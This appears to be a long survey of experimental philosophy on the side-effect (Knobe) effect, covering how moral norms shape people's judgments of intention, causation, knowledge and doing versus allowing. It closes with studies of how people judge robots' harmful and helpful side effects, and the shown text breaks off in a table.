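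2. We compare it with a default, which is roughly the attitude that anyone ought to have to an effect of that kind. People ought to be at least slightly against harming the environment and at least slightly in favor of helping it.
3. We call the effect intentional if the agent's attitude is far enough above the default, that is, toward the "in favor" end.

Here is the process with invented numbers, on a scale from −5 (strongly opposed) to +5 (strongly in favor), where 0 is indifference:

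| | Harming the environment | Helping the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Default attitude | −2 | +2 |
| Lowest attitude that counts as intentional (default + 1) | −1 | +3 |
| The chairman's attitude | 0 | 0 |
| Intentional? | yes | no |

The same numbers also fit judgments about other agents. Someone who badly wants the effect, at +4, counts as bringing it about intentionally in either story. Someone who regrets the harm, at −2, is below the threshold of −1 and so doesn't count as causing it intentionally. Hindriks, in *Normativity in Action* (2014), reports an experiment by Guglielmo and Malle in which 87% called the harm intentional when the chairman was indifferent, but 40% did when he thought it unfortunate. For an effect that is neither good nor bad, the default is 0 and indifference again falls short. Hindriks cites Nadelhoffer's story about a hunter who shoots a deer, knowing that the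 noise will scare off an eagle and not caring whether it does. Only 35% of people said he made the eagle fly away intentionally.

The account also fits Liao and colleagues' finding that Chinese students who cared more about the environment were more likely to call the harm intentional. Readers who care a lot might set the default for harm at −4, far below the chairman's indifference, while readers who hardly care might set it at 0.

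Readers can set the default before they know anything about this chairman, so they don't have to blame him before judging whether he acted intentionally. This agrees with another of Guglielmo and Malle's findings, reported by Knobe, that people generally decide whether an act was intentional before they decide whether to blame the agent.

### Other words for attitudes

If people judge attitudes against a default, the asymmetry should also appear with words other than "intentionally". Pettit and Knobe tested several other words on groups of 37 to 62 philosophy students, and took the figures for "desire" from a study by Tannenbaum, Ditto and Pizarro. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

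| What the agent did or felt | Bad effect | Good effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to bring it about | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Had a desire to bring it about | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Advocated it | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Was in favor of it | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Was opposed to it | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The story for "advocated" and "in favor of" was about an assistant manager at a coffee chain who argues for a profitable new procedure that will mean more work, or less, for the employees. People didn't clearly agree that he was in favor of either effect, but they rejected the claim less strongly when the effect was extra work. Pettit and Knobe explain this by supposing that some words require an attitude further above the default than others. If "in favor of" requires two points on the invented scale, indifference to a harm is exactly at the threshold, so people should be unsure. If "intended" requires three, the chairman falls short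 by one point for harm and five for help. This would explain why people mostly deny that he intended either effect, but less firmly for the harm.

"Opposed" should show the reverse pattern, because it requires an attitude below the default. To test this, Pettit and Knobe described an executive who rejects a policy because it would reduce profits. The policy would also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, and the executive says he doesn't care about the environment. As they predicted, students were more willing to say that he was opposed to helping the environment than to harming it.

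Pettit and Knobe also found an asymmetry that their account doesn't predict. In their vignette, a man desperately wants to defuse a bomb (or, in the other version, to detonate it) and presses keys at random, knowing he has a one in ten million chance of hitting the right code. Students agreed almost equally that he wanted to succeed (6.6 for defusing and 6.5 for detonating), but they agreed more that he *intended* to detonate the bomb (5.6) than that he intended to defuse it (3.8). The outcome is his goal, not a side effect, and he strongly wants it in both versions. If morality changes the standard for intention here, it must change how likely success has to be. Pettit and Knobe hoped that someone would find a single process behind both asymmetries.

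### Whether the standard changes or the attitude does

The view that the harmful chairman really has a worse attitude can also explain most of these results. If readers think he wants the harm a little, they will agree more strongly that he decided on it and desired it. The default account instead holds that readers can see the same attitude in both chairmen and apply a different standard to each. We can separate the two explanations by making the attitudes equal and checking whether the asymmetry remains.

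Cova's *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* describes a test of this kind by Guglielmo and Malle, who wrote a story in which the chairman is joyful about helping the environment. People rated his desire to help about as high as the original chairman's desire to harm (3.67 and 3.55). But only 56% said he helped intentionally, while 87% said the original chairman harmed intentionally. Cova reports that later studies replicated the result, and that people's moral expectations statistically accounted for the remaining difference.

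This is good evidence against explaining the whole asymmetry by perceived desire, but it is also a problem for the simplest version of the default account. If people judge desire against the same default as intentional action, then equal desire ratings mean that both chairmen are equally far above their defaults. The harmful chairman might be at 0 with a default of −2, for example, and the joyful one at +4 with a default of +2. "Intentionally" should apply equally well to both, but it doesn't. Pettit and Knobe don't claim that every word uses the same scale, so they can say that moral expectations affect "intentionally" more than "desire", but they give no reason to expect this.

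### Breaking a norm and following one

Richard Holton proposed an account in 2010 that doesn't need a scale of attitudes. In Cova's summary, a person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but a person follows a norm intentionally only if it guides him, meaning he would have acted differently if the norm had been different. A driver who notices that she is doing 50 in a 30 zone, and carries on because she wants to get home, is breaking the speed limit intentionally even though that isn't her aim. A driver whose old van can't go faster than 30 is keeping to the limit, but not intentionally. The harmful chairman is like the first driver because he knows he is doing something he shouldn't. The helpful chairman is like the van driver because he would have started the program whatever the norm about the environment was.

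Holton's account is simple, and it makes the usual answers look quite reasonable. However, it needs people to take a further step, from "he intentionally broke the norm against harming the environment" to "he intentionally harmed the environment". A bigger problem is that far fewer people call the harm intentional when the chairman thinks it unfortunate. He breaks the norm just as knowingly as a chairman who doesn't care, so on Holton's account people should find the harm just as intentional.

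### Violations as evidence

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, treat norms as evidence about what someone is thinking. We learn more about people when they break a norm than when they follow one, because they must have had some reason to go against it. We learn little from people who do what everyone should do, since they may be acting from conviction, from habit or to avoid trouble. Uttich and Lombrozo call this the "rational scientist" view because it holds that people use morality to work out facts about a mind, as a scientist might use any other clue.

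Suppose that, of 100 chairmen, 50 are indifferent to the environment and 50 care about it, and that 90% of the indifferent ones would approve a harmful plan but only 10% of those who care would. A helpful plan gives neither group a reason to refuse, so suppose that 90% of each would approve it.

| Plan | Indifferent chairmen who approve | Caring chairmen who approve | Share of approvers who are indifferent |
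|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Helpful | 45 | 45 | 45 of 90 (50%) |

Before the decision, a chairman has a 50% chance of being indifferent. That chance rises to 90% if he approves the harmful plan but stays at 50% if he approves the helpful one.

Knobe's readers don't have to infer the chairman's indifference from his decision, because he states it. If they believe him completely, neither decision can tell them more about his indifference. If they are only 95% sure he is indifferent, his approving the harmful plan would raise their confidence to about 99%, and his approving the helpful one would leave it at 95%. That four-point difference can't explain a gap of 60 or 80 points in judgments of intentionality. Even a large difference wouldn't explain why an indifferent man harms the environment intentionally but doesn't help it intentionally.

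Uttich and Lombrozo could reply that the harmful chairman shows more than indifference, such as a willingness to do damage or even a slight desire to do it. This seems plausible, since "I don't care" doesn't rule out either. But their account then becomes a theory of how readers come to see a worse attitude in him, which is how Cova classifies it. It would also have to explain the story of the joyful chairman.

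The experimental evidence for the account is mixed. Bownds (2010) reports on his blog that Uttich and Lombrozo separately varied whether the norm was moral or conventional, whether the agent broke it, and whether the outcome was harmful or helpful, and that their results supported the rational scientist view. In *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*, Papadopoulos used psychiatric diagnoses to change which norms participants applied to an agent, but his first series of studies did not produce the predicted results.

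### Ignoring a reason

The philosopher Frank Hindriks objects to Knobe's account because it makes intentional action depend on something outside the agent's mind. Whether an effect is good or bad is a fact about the effect, or about what the reader thinks of it, and the agent may not know it. Hindriks proposes that people find a side effect intentional when the agent ignores a reason against causing it. He uses "reason" to mean a consideration that should influence someone, whether or not it does. The chairman who harms the environment knows that the damage counts against his plan, doesn't care, and goes ahead. The chairman who helps the environment also ignores a reason, but it is a reason *for* the plan.

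Hindriks explains why only one of these matters by looking at what praise and blame require. We praise people for a good result only if they were aiming at it, but we can blame them for a bad result that they merely failed to take seriously. He thinks the word "intentionally" is useful because it marks this difference. On his account, the agent has to believe that there is a reason against what he is doing, so the reader's opinion of the effect doesn't matter.

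An earlier counterexample shows why Hindriks also requires indifference. In a story by Knobe and Mendlow, a terrorist finds that his son is in a nightclub where someone else has planted a bomb. He defuses it to save his son, although he knows he will also save the Americans inside, which he thinks is wrong. He sees a reason against defusing the bomb, but only 23% of people in one of Cova's studies said that he saved the Americans intentionally. Hindriks can answer that the terrorist agonizes over the decision, so he doesn't ignore the reason.

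Cova therefore wrote stories about an agent who is indifferent but has values opposite to the reader's. Joe grew up in a racist family and believes he ought to want non-white people dead, but he has never managed to hate them and doesn't care what happens to them. He diverts a runaway trolley to save five white workmen. In one version this kills a Black workman on the side track, and in the other it also saves a Black workman on the main track. If people's judgments depend on the agent's own view of his reasons, they should be more inclined to call the rescue intentional than the death, or call neither intentional. If their judgments depend on the reader's view, they should be more inclined to call the death intentional.

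In a second study, Cova asked the same questions about the original chairmen. After he removed people who didn't see the effect as a side effect, 83 participants remained in the first study and 91 in the second. The averages are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about the agent | Workman dies | Workman saved | Environment harmed | Environment helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He did it intentionally | 4.30 | 3.07 | 5.35 | 1.61 |
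| He thought it was a reason not to act | 2.16 | 3.80 | 1.65 | 1.88 |
| He should have been reluctant | 4.43 | 2.04 | 5.30 | 1.69 |

In both studies, people found an effect more intentional when they thought the agent should have been reluctant to cause it, regardless of what the agent himself thought. The second study is stronger evidence against Hindriks's account because it concerns the result he wanted to explain. People didn't think the harmful chairman saw the damage as a reason against his program, and they rated him no differently from the helpful chairman on this question. Cova concludes that we should reject Hindriks's account, along with most others that rely on the agent's own evaluation of the effect.

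Hindriks could reply that people may have taken the statement that the chairman "thought that harming the environment counted as a reason" not to act to mean that he gave the harm some weight, which he obviously didn't. Hindriks only needs the chairman to know that he should have given it some weight. Participants gave somewhat higher ratings to the statement that the chairman thought he would be blameworthy for the harm (3.25, compared with 1.80 for the help), which suggests that they credited him with at least a little of this awareness. But 3.25 is still below the midpoint of the scale, so it is only weak support for Hindriks.

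Cova's results don't clearly support the default account either. The rating of 4.30 for the workman's death is barely above the midpoint. In the trolley stories, people's judgments of intentionality also correlated more strongly with the attitude they saw in Joe (r = .43) than with the attitude they thought he should have had (r = −.25). In the chairman stories, the correlation was slightly stronger for the expected attitude (r = −.80) than for the perceived one (r = .73), but both figures are inflated because they combine the harm and help stories.

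Cova nevertheless thinks that Hindriks was right to want "intentionally" to describe the agent's mind, and that a default account can allow for this. His example is a school fire in which five of ten children die and five survive. Most people say that many children died, but not that many survived. "Many" still describes a number, but what we hope for or expect affects how large that number has to be. In the same way, "intentionally" could describe the agent's attitude even though a moral expectation decides how favorable the attitude has to be. We would then have to give up the assumption that if two people have the same attitude, either both acted intentionally or neither did.

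### Laws and arbitrary rules

These accounts make different predictions when breaking a norm is the right thing to do. In 2007 Knobe described an executive in Nazi Germany who changes his company to raise profits. He knows the change will violate a law meant to help the regime identify people for persecution, and he doesn't care. In a second version, the change fulfills the law's requirements. People tend to say that he violated the law intentionally but not that he fulfilled it intentionally, although almost everyone today would think violating it was better.

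If the default follows from what readers sincerely believe is right, they should give the opposite answers. People ought to favor breaking such a law, so indifference should fall short of the default. Knobe answers that the relevant judgment is fast, automatic and unconscious, which Pettit and Knobe list as one of the two main views of how such judgments work. A reader's first reaction to lawbreaking might then be negative, even if she approves of it a moment later. This defends the account but makes it harder to test, because researchers can no longer identify the default just by asking people what they think is right.

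Holton can explain the result without any such addition, since the executive knowingly breaks one law and isn't guided by the other. But the choice of verbs may explain part of the result. "Intentionally fulfilled a requirement" suggests that someone was trying to comply, more strongly than "intentionally helped" suggests that someone was trying to help. Hindriks argues that his account also explains the case, but Cova found that very few participants thought the agent saw either violating or fulfilling the law as a reason not to act.

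Arbitrary rules offer a simpler test of whether the norm has to be moral. *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* (Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues, 2015) reports that Uttich and Lombrozo found the usual pattern in adults when the side effect merely broke or followed a conventional rule. Rakoczy and colleagues wanted to know whether young children would show it too. If they did, it would be less likely that people first learn the habit for moral cases and then just extend it to conventional ones.

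They also wanted to correct a fault in earlier experiments with children, which used a story about a boy who brings a frog to a girl's house. In the version where the frog will upset her, he brings it "anyway". In the version where it will please her, he brings it "just for himself". "Anyway" suggests that he considered her feelings and overrode them, so the children may have been responding to that word rather than to the outcome.

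In the new experiment, German children aged four and five watched animated stories on a laptop. In one, Anna wants to let a mouse out of its cage to play with it, and her sister tells her a bunny will come out as well. In the moral version, this either makes baby Timmy happy or frightens him. In the conventional version, the story takes place in Filla Land, where the rule is that bunnies are, or are not, supposed to run around the room. Anna says she doesn't care and just wants to play with the mouse. Each child watched two stories with a good side effect and two with a bad one, and said for each whether the agent had caused the side effect intentionally.

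The 46 children who answered every comprehension question correctly judged side effects that frightened someone or broke a rule to be more intentional than those that pleased someone or followed one. The difference was statistically significant, and Rakoczy and colleagues found no sign that it depended on the type of norm. With only 23 children for each type, though, they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the types. The children said "yes" to only about half of the bad side effects, a lower share than in most of the earlier studies, so the wording may explain some of what those studies found.

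Rakoczy and colleagues take their result as evidence that people are reasoning sensibly about minds, and that blame isn't distorting their judgment. The result does make a specifically moral explanation less likely, but four-year-olds can disapprove of a girl who breaks an arbitrary rule, and the experiment didn't measure whether they did. It also doesn't favor one norm account over another, since all of them can cover arbitrary rules. Behavior that is acceptable but unusual would be a better test of these accounts. As Proft and colleagues point out, Holton's account applies only to norms about what people *ought* to do. Uttich and Lombrozo's account should also apply to behavior that is merely unusual.

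### The cost of missing a harmful intention

None of these accounts explains why people would come to judge harm by a different standard. One possibility is that mistakes about harm have worse consequences. In 2022 the psychologist Cory Clark proposed that failing to blame someone whom blame could have deterred does more damage than blaming someone whom it couldn't. She drew on error management theory, an idea from evolutionary psychology that when one kind of mistake is worse than another, natural selection favors minds that make the less harmful mistake more often. Smoke alarms are similarly designed to risk false alarms, because missing a fire is much worse.

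Suppose that missing a harmful intention is nine times as bad as wrongly suspecting one. It then makes sense to call a harm intentional whenever the chance that it was intended is above 10%, because the two risks balance at that point (10% × 9 = 90% × 1). If both mistakes about help are equally bad, the threshold for help is 50%. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that each chairman meant to cause the effect should then call the harm intentional and the help unintentional. Whether this counts as a bias is partly a matter of perspective, since a low threshold can be the right one even when most of the suspicions it produces are false, as with a sensitive smoke alarm.

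The proposal implies that worse harm should lower the threshold further. *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?* (Oda, 2023) tested this on 258 Japanese adults, using Knobe's story about the lieutenant but changing the squad to ten men. In three harm versions, the lieutenant sends them into the line of fire and none, five or all ten die. In the help version, he moves them out of it and nobody dies. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 0 to 8.

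| Version | Intentional | Blame (or praise, for help) |
|---|---|---|
| Help, nobody dies | 5 | not reported |
| Harm, nobody dies | 7 | 6 |
| Harm, five die | 8 | 7 |
| Harm, ten die | 8 | 7 |

People blamed the lieutenant more when soldiers died, but the number of deaths did not significantly affect how intentional they thought the effect was. They rated the harm as more intentional than the help even when nobody died in either version. Their judgments of intentionality apparently depended on what the lieutenant expected rather than on what happened. This fits the norm accounts well, because a lieutenant who expects deaths and doesn't care has the same attitude however many soldiers die.

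Oda doesn't think this rules the proposal out, and the experiment did leave little room for an effect. Even when nobody died, 48% of participants gave the highest rating, and this rose to 59% in the other two harm versions. The men's deaths are also in the past, whereas people detect a dangerous person to prevent what he might do next. Oda suggests varying whether the agent will go on making such decisions. If error management explains the asymmetry, people should be more likely to call the harm intentional when the lieutenant is about to command another squad than when he is about to retire.

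## The same asymmetry in judgments of cause, knowledge and doing

Most of the explanations so far are about how people judge an agent's attitude. But moral judgment also seems to affect whether people say that someone caused an outcome, knew it would happen, or brought it about rather than only letting it happen. Pettit and Knobe had already argued, from their results with words like "decided" and "opposed", that the chairman effect doesn't come from a peculiarity of the concept of intentional action. Findings about cause and knowledge would extend their argument to judgments that aren't about anyone's wishes.

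### Who caused the shortage of pens

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), Knobe and the philosopher Ben Fraser described a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, despite her reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take one. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

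Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Yet both did the same thing, and a pen would have been left on the desk if either of them had not taken one.

Knobe and Fraser wrote the story to test the philosopher Julia Driver's suggestion that people might pick out the unusual action as the cause, and that wrong actions seem more causal only because they tend to be unusual. In the story, professors routinely take pens, so the professor's action is wrong but typical. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, point out that one of the first two studies of the pen story had only 18 participants. But they had found the same thing with another story, in which a computer system crashes because two employees log in at once. People were more likely to say that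 the employee who used a forbidden terminal caused the crash than that the employee who used the permitted terminal did.

In these experiments, unlike the chairman experiment, neither the professor nor the assistant foresees the shortage, so it isn't a side effect in the same sense. The outcome is also equally bad whichever person we ask about, but the two differ in whether they were allowed to do what they did.

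Mark Alicke published a related result in 1992. In his scenario, a man speeds home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents, and hits another car at an intersection. Another factor, such as oil on the road, also contributes to the crash. People were more likely to name the driver as the main cause when he was speeding home to hide the cocaine, even though his reason for speeding made no difference to how the cars collided.

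### Three explanations

Knobe and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2009 that norms affect which alternatives people consider. We often decide what caused an event by imagining how things could have gone otherwise, and when someone breaks a norm, we imagine him following it. So readers of the pen story imagine the professor leaving the pens alone, in which case the receptionist would have one. She would also have one if the assistant had left them alone, but that alternative seems irrelevant. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, develop a formal theory from the idea that people simulate alternatives.

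A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a reader imagines 100 versions of that Monday morning. Because professors aren't supposed to take pens, she imagines the professor taking one in only 20 of them, but she imagines the assistant taking one in 80. If the two choices are independent, the mornings divide up like this:

| | Assistant takes a pen | Assistant doesn't |
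|---|---|---|
| **Professor takes a pen** | 16 (no pens left) | 4 |
| **Professor doesn't** | 64 | 16 |

The pens run out on 16 of the 20 mornings when the professor takes one (80%), but on only 16 of the 80 mornings when the assistant does (20%). The professor's choice therefore seems to make much more difference, even though the calculation doesn't involve blame. If both people were allowed to take pens and someone imagined each of them taking one 80 times, the two percentages would be equal.

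Alicke applies the blame-distortion view to judgments of cause. He thinks people exaggerate the part played by the professor, or the driver with the cocaine, because they want to blame him. On this view their judgment is an error, whereas for Hitchcock and Knobe it comes from the ordinary way people pick out causes.

The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think the question is ambiguous. "Who caused the problem?" can be about how the problem came about or about who is accountable for it. If people hear it in the second way, "the professor" is a sensible answer, but it gives no evidence about how they think causes work. Sytsma and colleagues defend a similar "responsibility view". They hold that the ordinary concept of causing something, at least as applied to people, is already close to the concept of being responsible for it, so they don't think people are switching between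 two meanings.

### Making the causal question plain

Researchers can test the accountability explanation against the other two by making it obvious that the question is about how things work. The effect of norms should then disappear if people had only been answering a question about accountability. It should remain if people misjudge the rule-breaker's contribution because they blame him, or if they keep imagining that he followed the rule.

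In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, Samland and Waldmann had participants learn what led to what from a series of separate trials instead of from a story. Norms no longer influenced their causal judgments. The accountability explanation predicts this result, but using a series of trials also changes the task. Someone who watches the same causes operate many times learns a general rule about them, while a reader of the pen story has to pick out one person as the cause of a single event. Hitchcock and Knobe's proposal is about picking out a cause in a single case, so norms might matter less in the trials for that reason.

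Samland and Waldmann also found that norms affect judgments about people but not about the objects they use. In one story, Tom has two gardeners, Alex and Benni, and wants both to use only fertilizer A, because mixing two kinds could damage the plants. Alex uses A and Benni uses B, and the plants they look after dry up. Benni's use of the wrong fertilizer made people more inclined to choose him as the cause, but it didn't have the same effect when the question was about the two chemicals. People's judgments of Benni also depended on why he had used B. In some versions he decided to, and in others he picked it up by accident, Tom forgot to tell him about the rule, or Alex lied to him about it. *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge* (2016), which Samland and Waldmann wrote with two colleagues, likewise found that an agent's knowledge affects whether people choose him as the cause. Knowledge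 and deception are relevant to accountability but shouldn't matter to what dried out the plants.

Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, answer that people may imagine alternatives to what Benni did without thinking about alternatives to what the fertilizer did. They repeated the experiment with 610 people, 439 of whom passed the comprehension checks. Before the causal question, they asked whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener (or each chemical) could have done differently. The answers followed the same pattern as the causal judgments, and for the gardeners the two correlated fairly strongly (r = .65). This is limited support for their explanation, because asking whether it's relevant what Benni could have done differently comes close to asking whether he *should* have acted differently. People who wanted to hold him accountable could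 have expressed that in their answers to either the relevance question or the causal one.

Their second experiment is a better test, because it uses a norm that applies to objects. Professor Smith pulls the red lever on a department's vending machine, an administrative assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In the normal version, both levers dispense pencils and both people are allowed to take them. In the second, the professor knows that faculty aren't allowed to have the pencils. In the third, he is allowed to use the machine and wants an eraser, but the red lever is faulty and gives him a broken pencil as well. Participants named either the person or the lever that caused the problem, and could choose both.

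People tended to pick the professor but not his lever as the cause when he broke the rule, and the lever but not the professor when it malfunctioned. The story said that this lever malfunctioned frequently, and participants rated the malfunction as likely, so they weren't picking the lever just because its malfunction was unusual. People don't hold levers morally responsible, so it's hard to see how they could have been answering a question about moral responsibility. Alicke's explanation has the same difficulty, unless people were annoyed with the machine.

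Samland and Waldmann could reply that we do say faulty brakes were "responsible" for a crash. But "responsible" here only means that the brakes were the part that didn't do what it should have done, which is very close to what Hitchcock and Knobe say about causes. A more ordinary weakness of the experiment is that 145 of the 403 participants failed the comprehension checks for a rather complicated story, although Phillips and Kominsky report that the main results held under looser criteria. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, a later paper, also defends the counterfactual explanation.

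A third experiment removed norm-breaking. Participants read the normal version, and some then had to describe how the professor might not have taken a pencil, or how the red lever might not have dispensed one. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that each was a cause.

| What participants imagined | Professor caused it | Red lever caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 18 | 9 |
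| The professor acting differently | 33 | 10 |
| The lever working differently | 24 | 20 |

Imagining an alternative raised the rating mainly for whatever people had imagined differently, as Hitchcock and Knobe's account implies. Phillips and Kominsky describe the people in the second row as strongly agreeing that the professor was a cause, but 33 out of 100 is well on the side of disagreement. The task can make the professor seem more of a cause, but not nearly as much as Professor Smith does in the pen story.

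### Unusual behavior and bad defaults

If people single out norm violations because they imagine normal behavior in their place, they should treat unusual behavior the same way. Sytsma and colleagues disagree, and they distinguish behavior that is unusual for a group from behavior that is unusual for the person. For example, someone who always jaywalks and finally causes an accident seems more responsible for it than someone who jaywalked once, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely. Saying that everyone jaywalks is also a poor excuse. So on the responsibility view, what other people usually do should not affect who seems to have caused the problem, while a person's own habit should make him seem more of a cause.

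The results of their new studies of the pen story fitted both predictions. The second result is particularly hard for Hitchcock and Knobe to explain, since the professor's usual behavior ought to be less noticeable. But Phillips and Kominsky cite other work in which improbable events did seem more causal, and in the pen story a bad outcome leads naturally to a question about responsibility. The two sides may be describing different kinds of case, since people more readily take "Who caused the problem?" to be about accountability than "What caused the fire?"

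Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024), in *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect*, wrote eight stories, each with a self-interested agent who understands the side effect of the action and doesn't care about it. For each story they varied whether the good or the bad result would have occurred if the agent had done nothing, whether the side effect was good or bad, and whether the action broke a norm. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the stories, for example that Rowena caused her group to catch (or miss) the bus home.

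When things would otherwise have turned out well, people gave high causal ratings to agents who broke a norm and brought about harm, which is the familiar pattern. The pattern reversed when things would otherwise have turned out badly, with agents who followed a norm and brought about a good result getting more of the causal credit. A wish to blame can't explain this reversal, but an accountability reading is compatible with it if people also hold agents accountable for good results. The reversal fits most naturally with the idea that people compare what happened with a particular alternative, although Houlihan and colleagues say the precise mechanism isn't yet understood.

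### Whether the chairman knew

Both chairmen hear a prediction about the environment, and both predictions come true. If knowledge is true belief with good grounds, then either both chairmen knew or neither did. In 2010 the philosophers James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter asked 749 people to read about either the harm or the help and rate whether the chairman knew it would happen. People were more willing to say he knew about the harm than about the help. Beebe and Buckwalter named this the epistemic side-effect effect ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge").

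The main criticism is that readers may not give the evidence the same weight in both stories, even though it is worded the same way. A manager who wants approval for a program has good reason to promise that it will help the environment, and much less reason to invent a harm. Readers might also assume that company programs are more likely to damage the environment than to improve it. They could then reasonably conclude that the harm was more probable than the help, and that the chairman in the harm story was in a better position to know. Dalbauer and Hergovich found in 2013, using German versions of the stories, that people judge bad side effects to be more likely than good ones. On this account, the asymmetry is real but comes from people's estimates of probability rather than their concept of knowledge. Someone would still have to explain why bad side effects seem more likely, and moral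 judgment might be part of that explanation.

In 2012, Beebe, Mark Alfano and Brian Robinson suggested a different explanation. People have a reason to think about what they are doing when they are about to break a norm, but otherwise they can ignore the information they are given. The harming chairman is therefore more likely to have formed a definite belief about the environment. This explanation is also based on what the chairman is probably thinking, so it doesn't need a moral element in the concept of knowledge.

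Both suggestions also imply that the asymmetry in judgments of knowledge might explain part of the asymmetry in judgments of intentionality in the original experiment. Any readers who doubt that the helpful chairman really knew have a reason to deny that he helped intentionally. This probably doesn't explain most of the asymmetry, because many readers who accept that he knew would still say that he wasn't trying to help.

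### Ending a life and allowing it to end

Philosophers usually think that whether someone did harm or allowed it helps determine how bad the conduct was. Psychologists have evidence that ordinary people's moral judgments also depend on this distinction. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between acts and omissions affects moral judgment mainly because people see an act as more of a cause than an omission, while the distinction between means and side effects affects it through judgments of intention.

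In 2008 Fiery Cushman, Knobe and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested for an influence in the opposite direction. In one of their stories, Dr. Bennett has an unconscious homeless man on a respirator, who could live another week or two with the machine but will never wake up. Dr. Bennett disconnects him and he dies. In one version the doctor thinks the man should be able to die with dignity, and in the other he thinks the man is a bum who is wasting his time. Participants chose whether it was more accurate to say that the doctor *ended* the man's life or that he *allowed* it to end. They were more inclined to say that the contemptuous doctor had ended it.

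The doctor's reason may change more than how bad the act seems. Withdrawing a burdensome treatment for the patient's sake is a recognized part of medicine, and people commonly describe it as letting the patient die. A doctor who withdraws treatment to get his time back isn't doing that, so "allowed" may fit him less well even for someone who makes no moral judgment. The question also offered only two answers. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland point out in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* that psychologists who study causal judgment distinguish "enabling" from causing, while moral philosophers have mostly proceeded as if doing and allowing covered every case. Removing a machine that keeps someone alive might belong between doing and allowing, so people may have used moral considerations to choose between the two answers.

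If the effect is real, though, it matters for anyone who relies on the distinction between doing and allowing. Suppose a hospital ethics committee thinks a doctor did wrong because he killed a patient rather than just letting the patient die. If its members say "killed" partly because they already disapprove of him, the distinction gives their disapproval less support than they think.

### How much the breadth of the pattern proves

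Pettit and Knobe's argument is that one explanation for all of these judgments is better than a separate explanation for each, and that explanations confined to "intentionally" are therefore looking in the wrong place. How good this argument is depends partly on how similar the findings are. They are less similar than the phrase "the same asymmetry" suggests:

| Judgment | What differs between the cases | Is the outcome a foreseen side effect? |
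|---|---|---|
| Intentional, knew (the chairmen) | The effect is good or bad | Yes |
| Caused (pens) | The person was allowed to act or wasn't | No, nobody foresaw it |
| Caused (speeding driver) | His reason for hurrying | No, it was an accident |
| Ended or allowed (respirator) | The doctor's reason | No, the doctor meant the man to die |

Only the knowledge experiment repeats the chairman comparison. In the others, people also say more against someone who has done wrong, but this similarity is much looser and could easily have more than one source.

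The argument is most effective against explanations that depend on a special feature of intentional action. Machery's trade-off hypothesis, for example, gives no reason to think that the chairman *knew* more about a cost than about a benefit. Someone who thinks "intentionally" has two senses would have to find two senses of "know" and "cause" as well. Samland and Waldmann have in effect done this for "cause", but each new pair of senses makes the approach less attractive.

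The breadth of the pattern is much weaker evidence against explanations based on blame or on excuses. A wish to blame the chairman could distort any judgment that bears on his guilt, and "I didn't know", "I didn't cause it" and "I only let it happen" are excuses just as familiar as "I didn't do it intentionally". Knobe himself considers the possibility that something interferes with people's competence in judging causes as well as minds. So we can't tell from the breadth of the pattern whether people are making a mistake. Nor does it clearly support the default-attitude account, since neither causing something nor knowing about it belongs on a scale of attitudes. A broader theory about which alternatives people consider would cover more of the findings, and Phillips and Kominsky favor that theory.

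The effects also differ in size, but this is weaker evidence against a common source than it seems. When participants read that someone warned the chairman, they have little reason to doubt that he knew, so even a strong moral influence could move their ratings only slightly. Experiments also differ in their stories and scales, which makes their effect sizes hard to compare. Sripada's study of Acme Software allows a better comparison, because the same people judged both whether the chairman acted intentionally and whether he desired the effect. For all three organizations, the gap between harm and help was a quarter to a third smaller for desire than for intentional action. Whatever affects judgments of desire could therefore account for much of the asymmetry in "intentionally", and something more specific to that word could account for the rest.

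## How people judge side effects caused by robots and AI systems

Researchers can use robots to test how much of the side-effect effect remains when it is unclear whether the agent wants or values anything. If people call a robot's harmful side effects intentional as readily as a chairman's, they either treat the robot as if it had attitudes or use "intentionally" without thinking much about attitudes.

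### Humanoids and androids

In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) compared how people judge a human, a humanoid robot and an android. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person but is plainly a machine, whereas an android looks like a real human. People showed the usual asymmetry in judging intentionality for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid. Kegel and Ghanem suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

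This is plausible, but three agents are too few to establish a trend. Two robots can differ in many ways besides how human they look, and an effect can be significant for one and not the other without differing significantly between them. A series of robots ranging from a box on wheels to an android would be a better test.

Kegel and Ghanem also used mediation analysis and found that existing explanations of the effect could not account for the android result. Something else may explain that result, or questions designed for human agents may not work well for machines. Someone who can easily say what a chairman wanted may not know how to answer the same question about an android.

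*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments with vignettes about a human or a robot whose action had good or bad consequences. Some vignettes used "mentalistic" wording, which describes the agent's mind, as when the chairman in Knobe's story says he doesn't care. In others, the researchers removed this wording and clarified the question about moral responsibility.

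| Vignette | Agent | Intentionality ratings | Responsibility, or praise and blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mental terms | Human | Higher for bad consequences | Higher for bad consequences |
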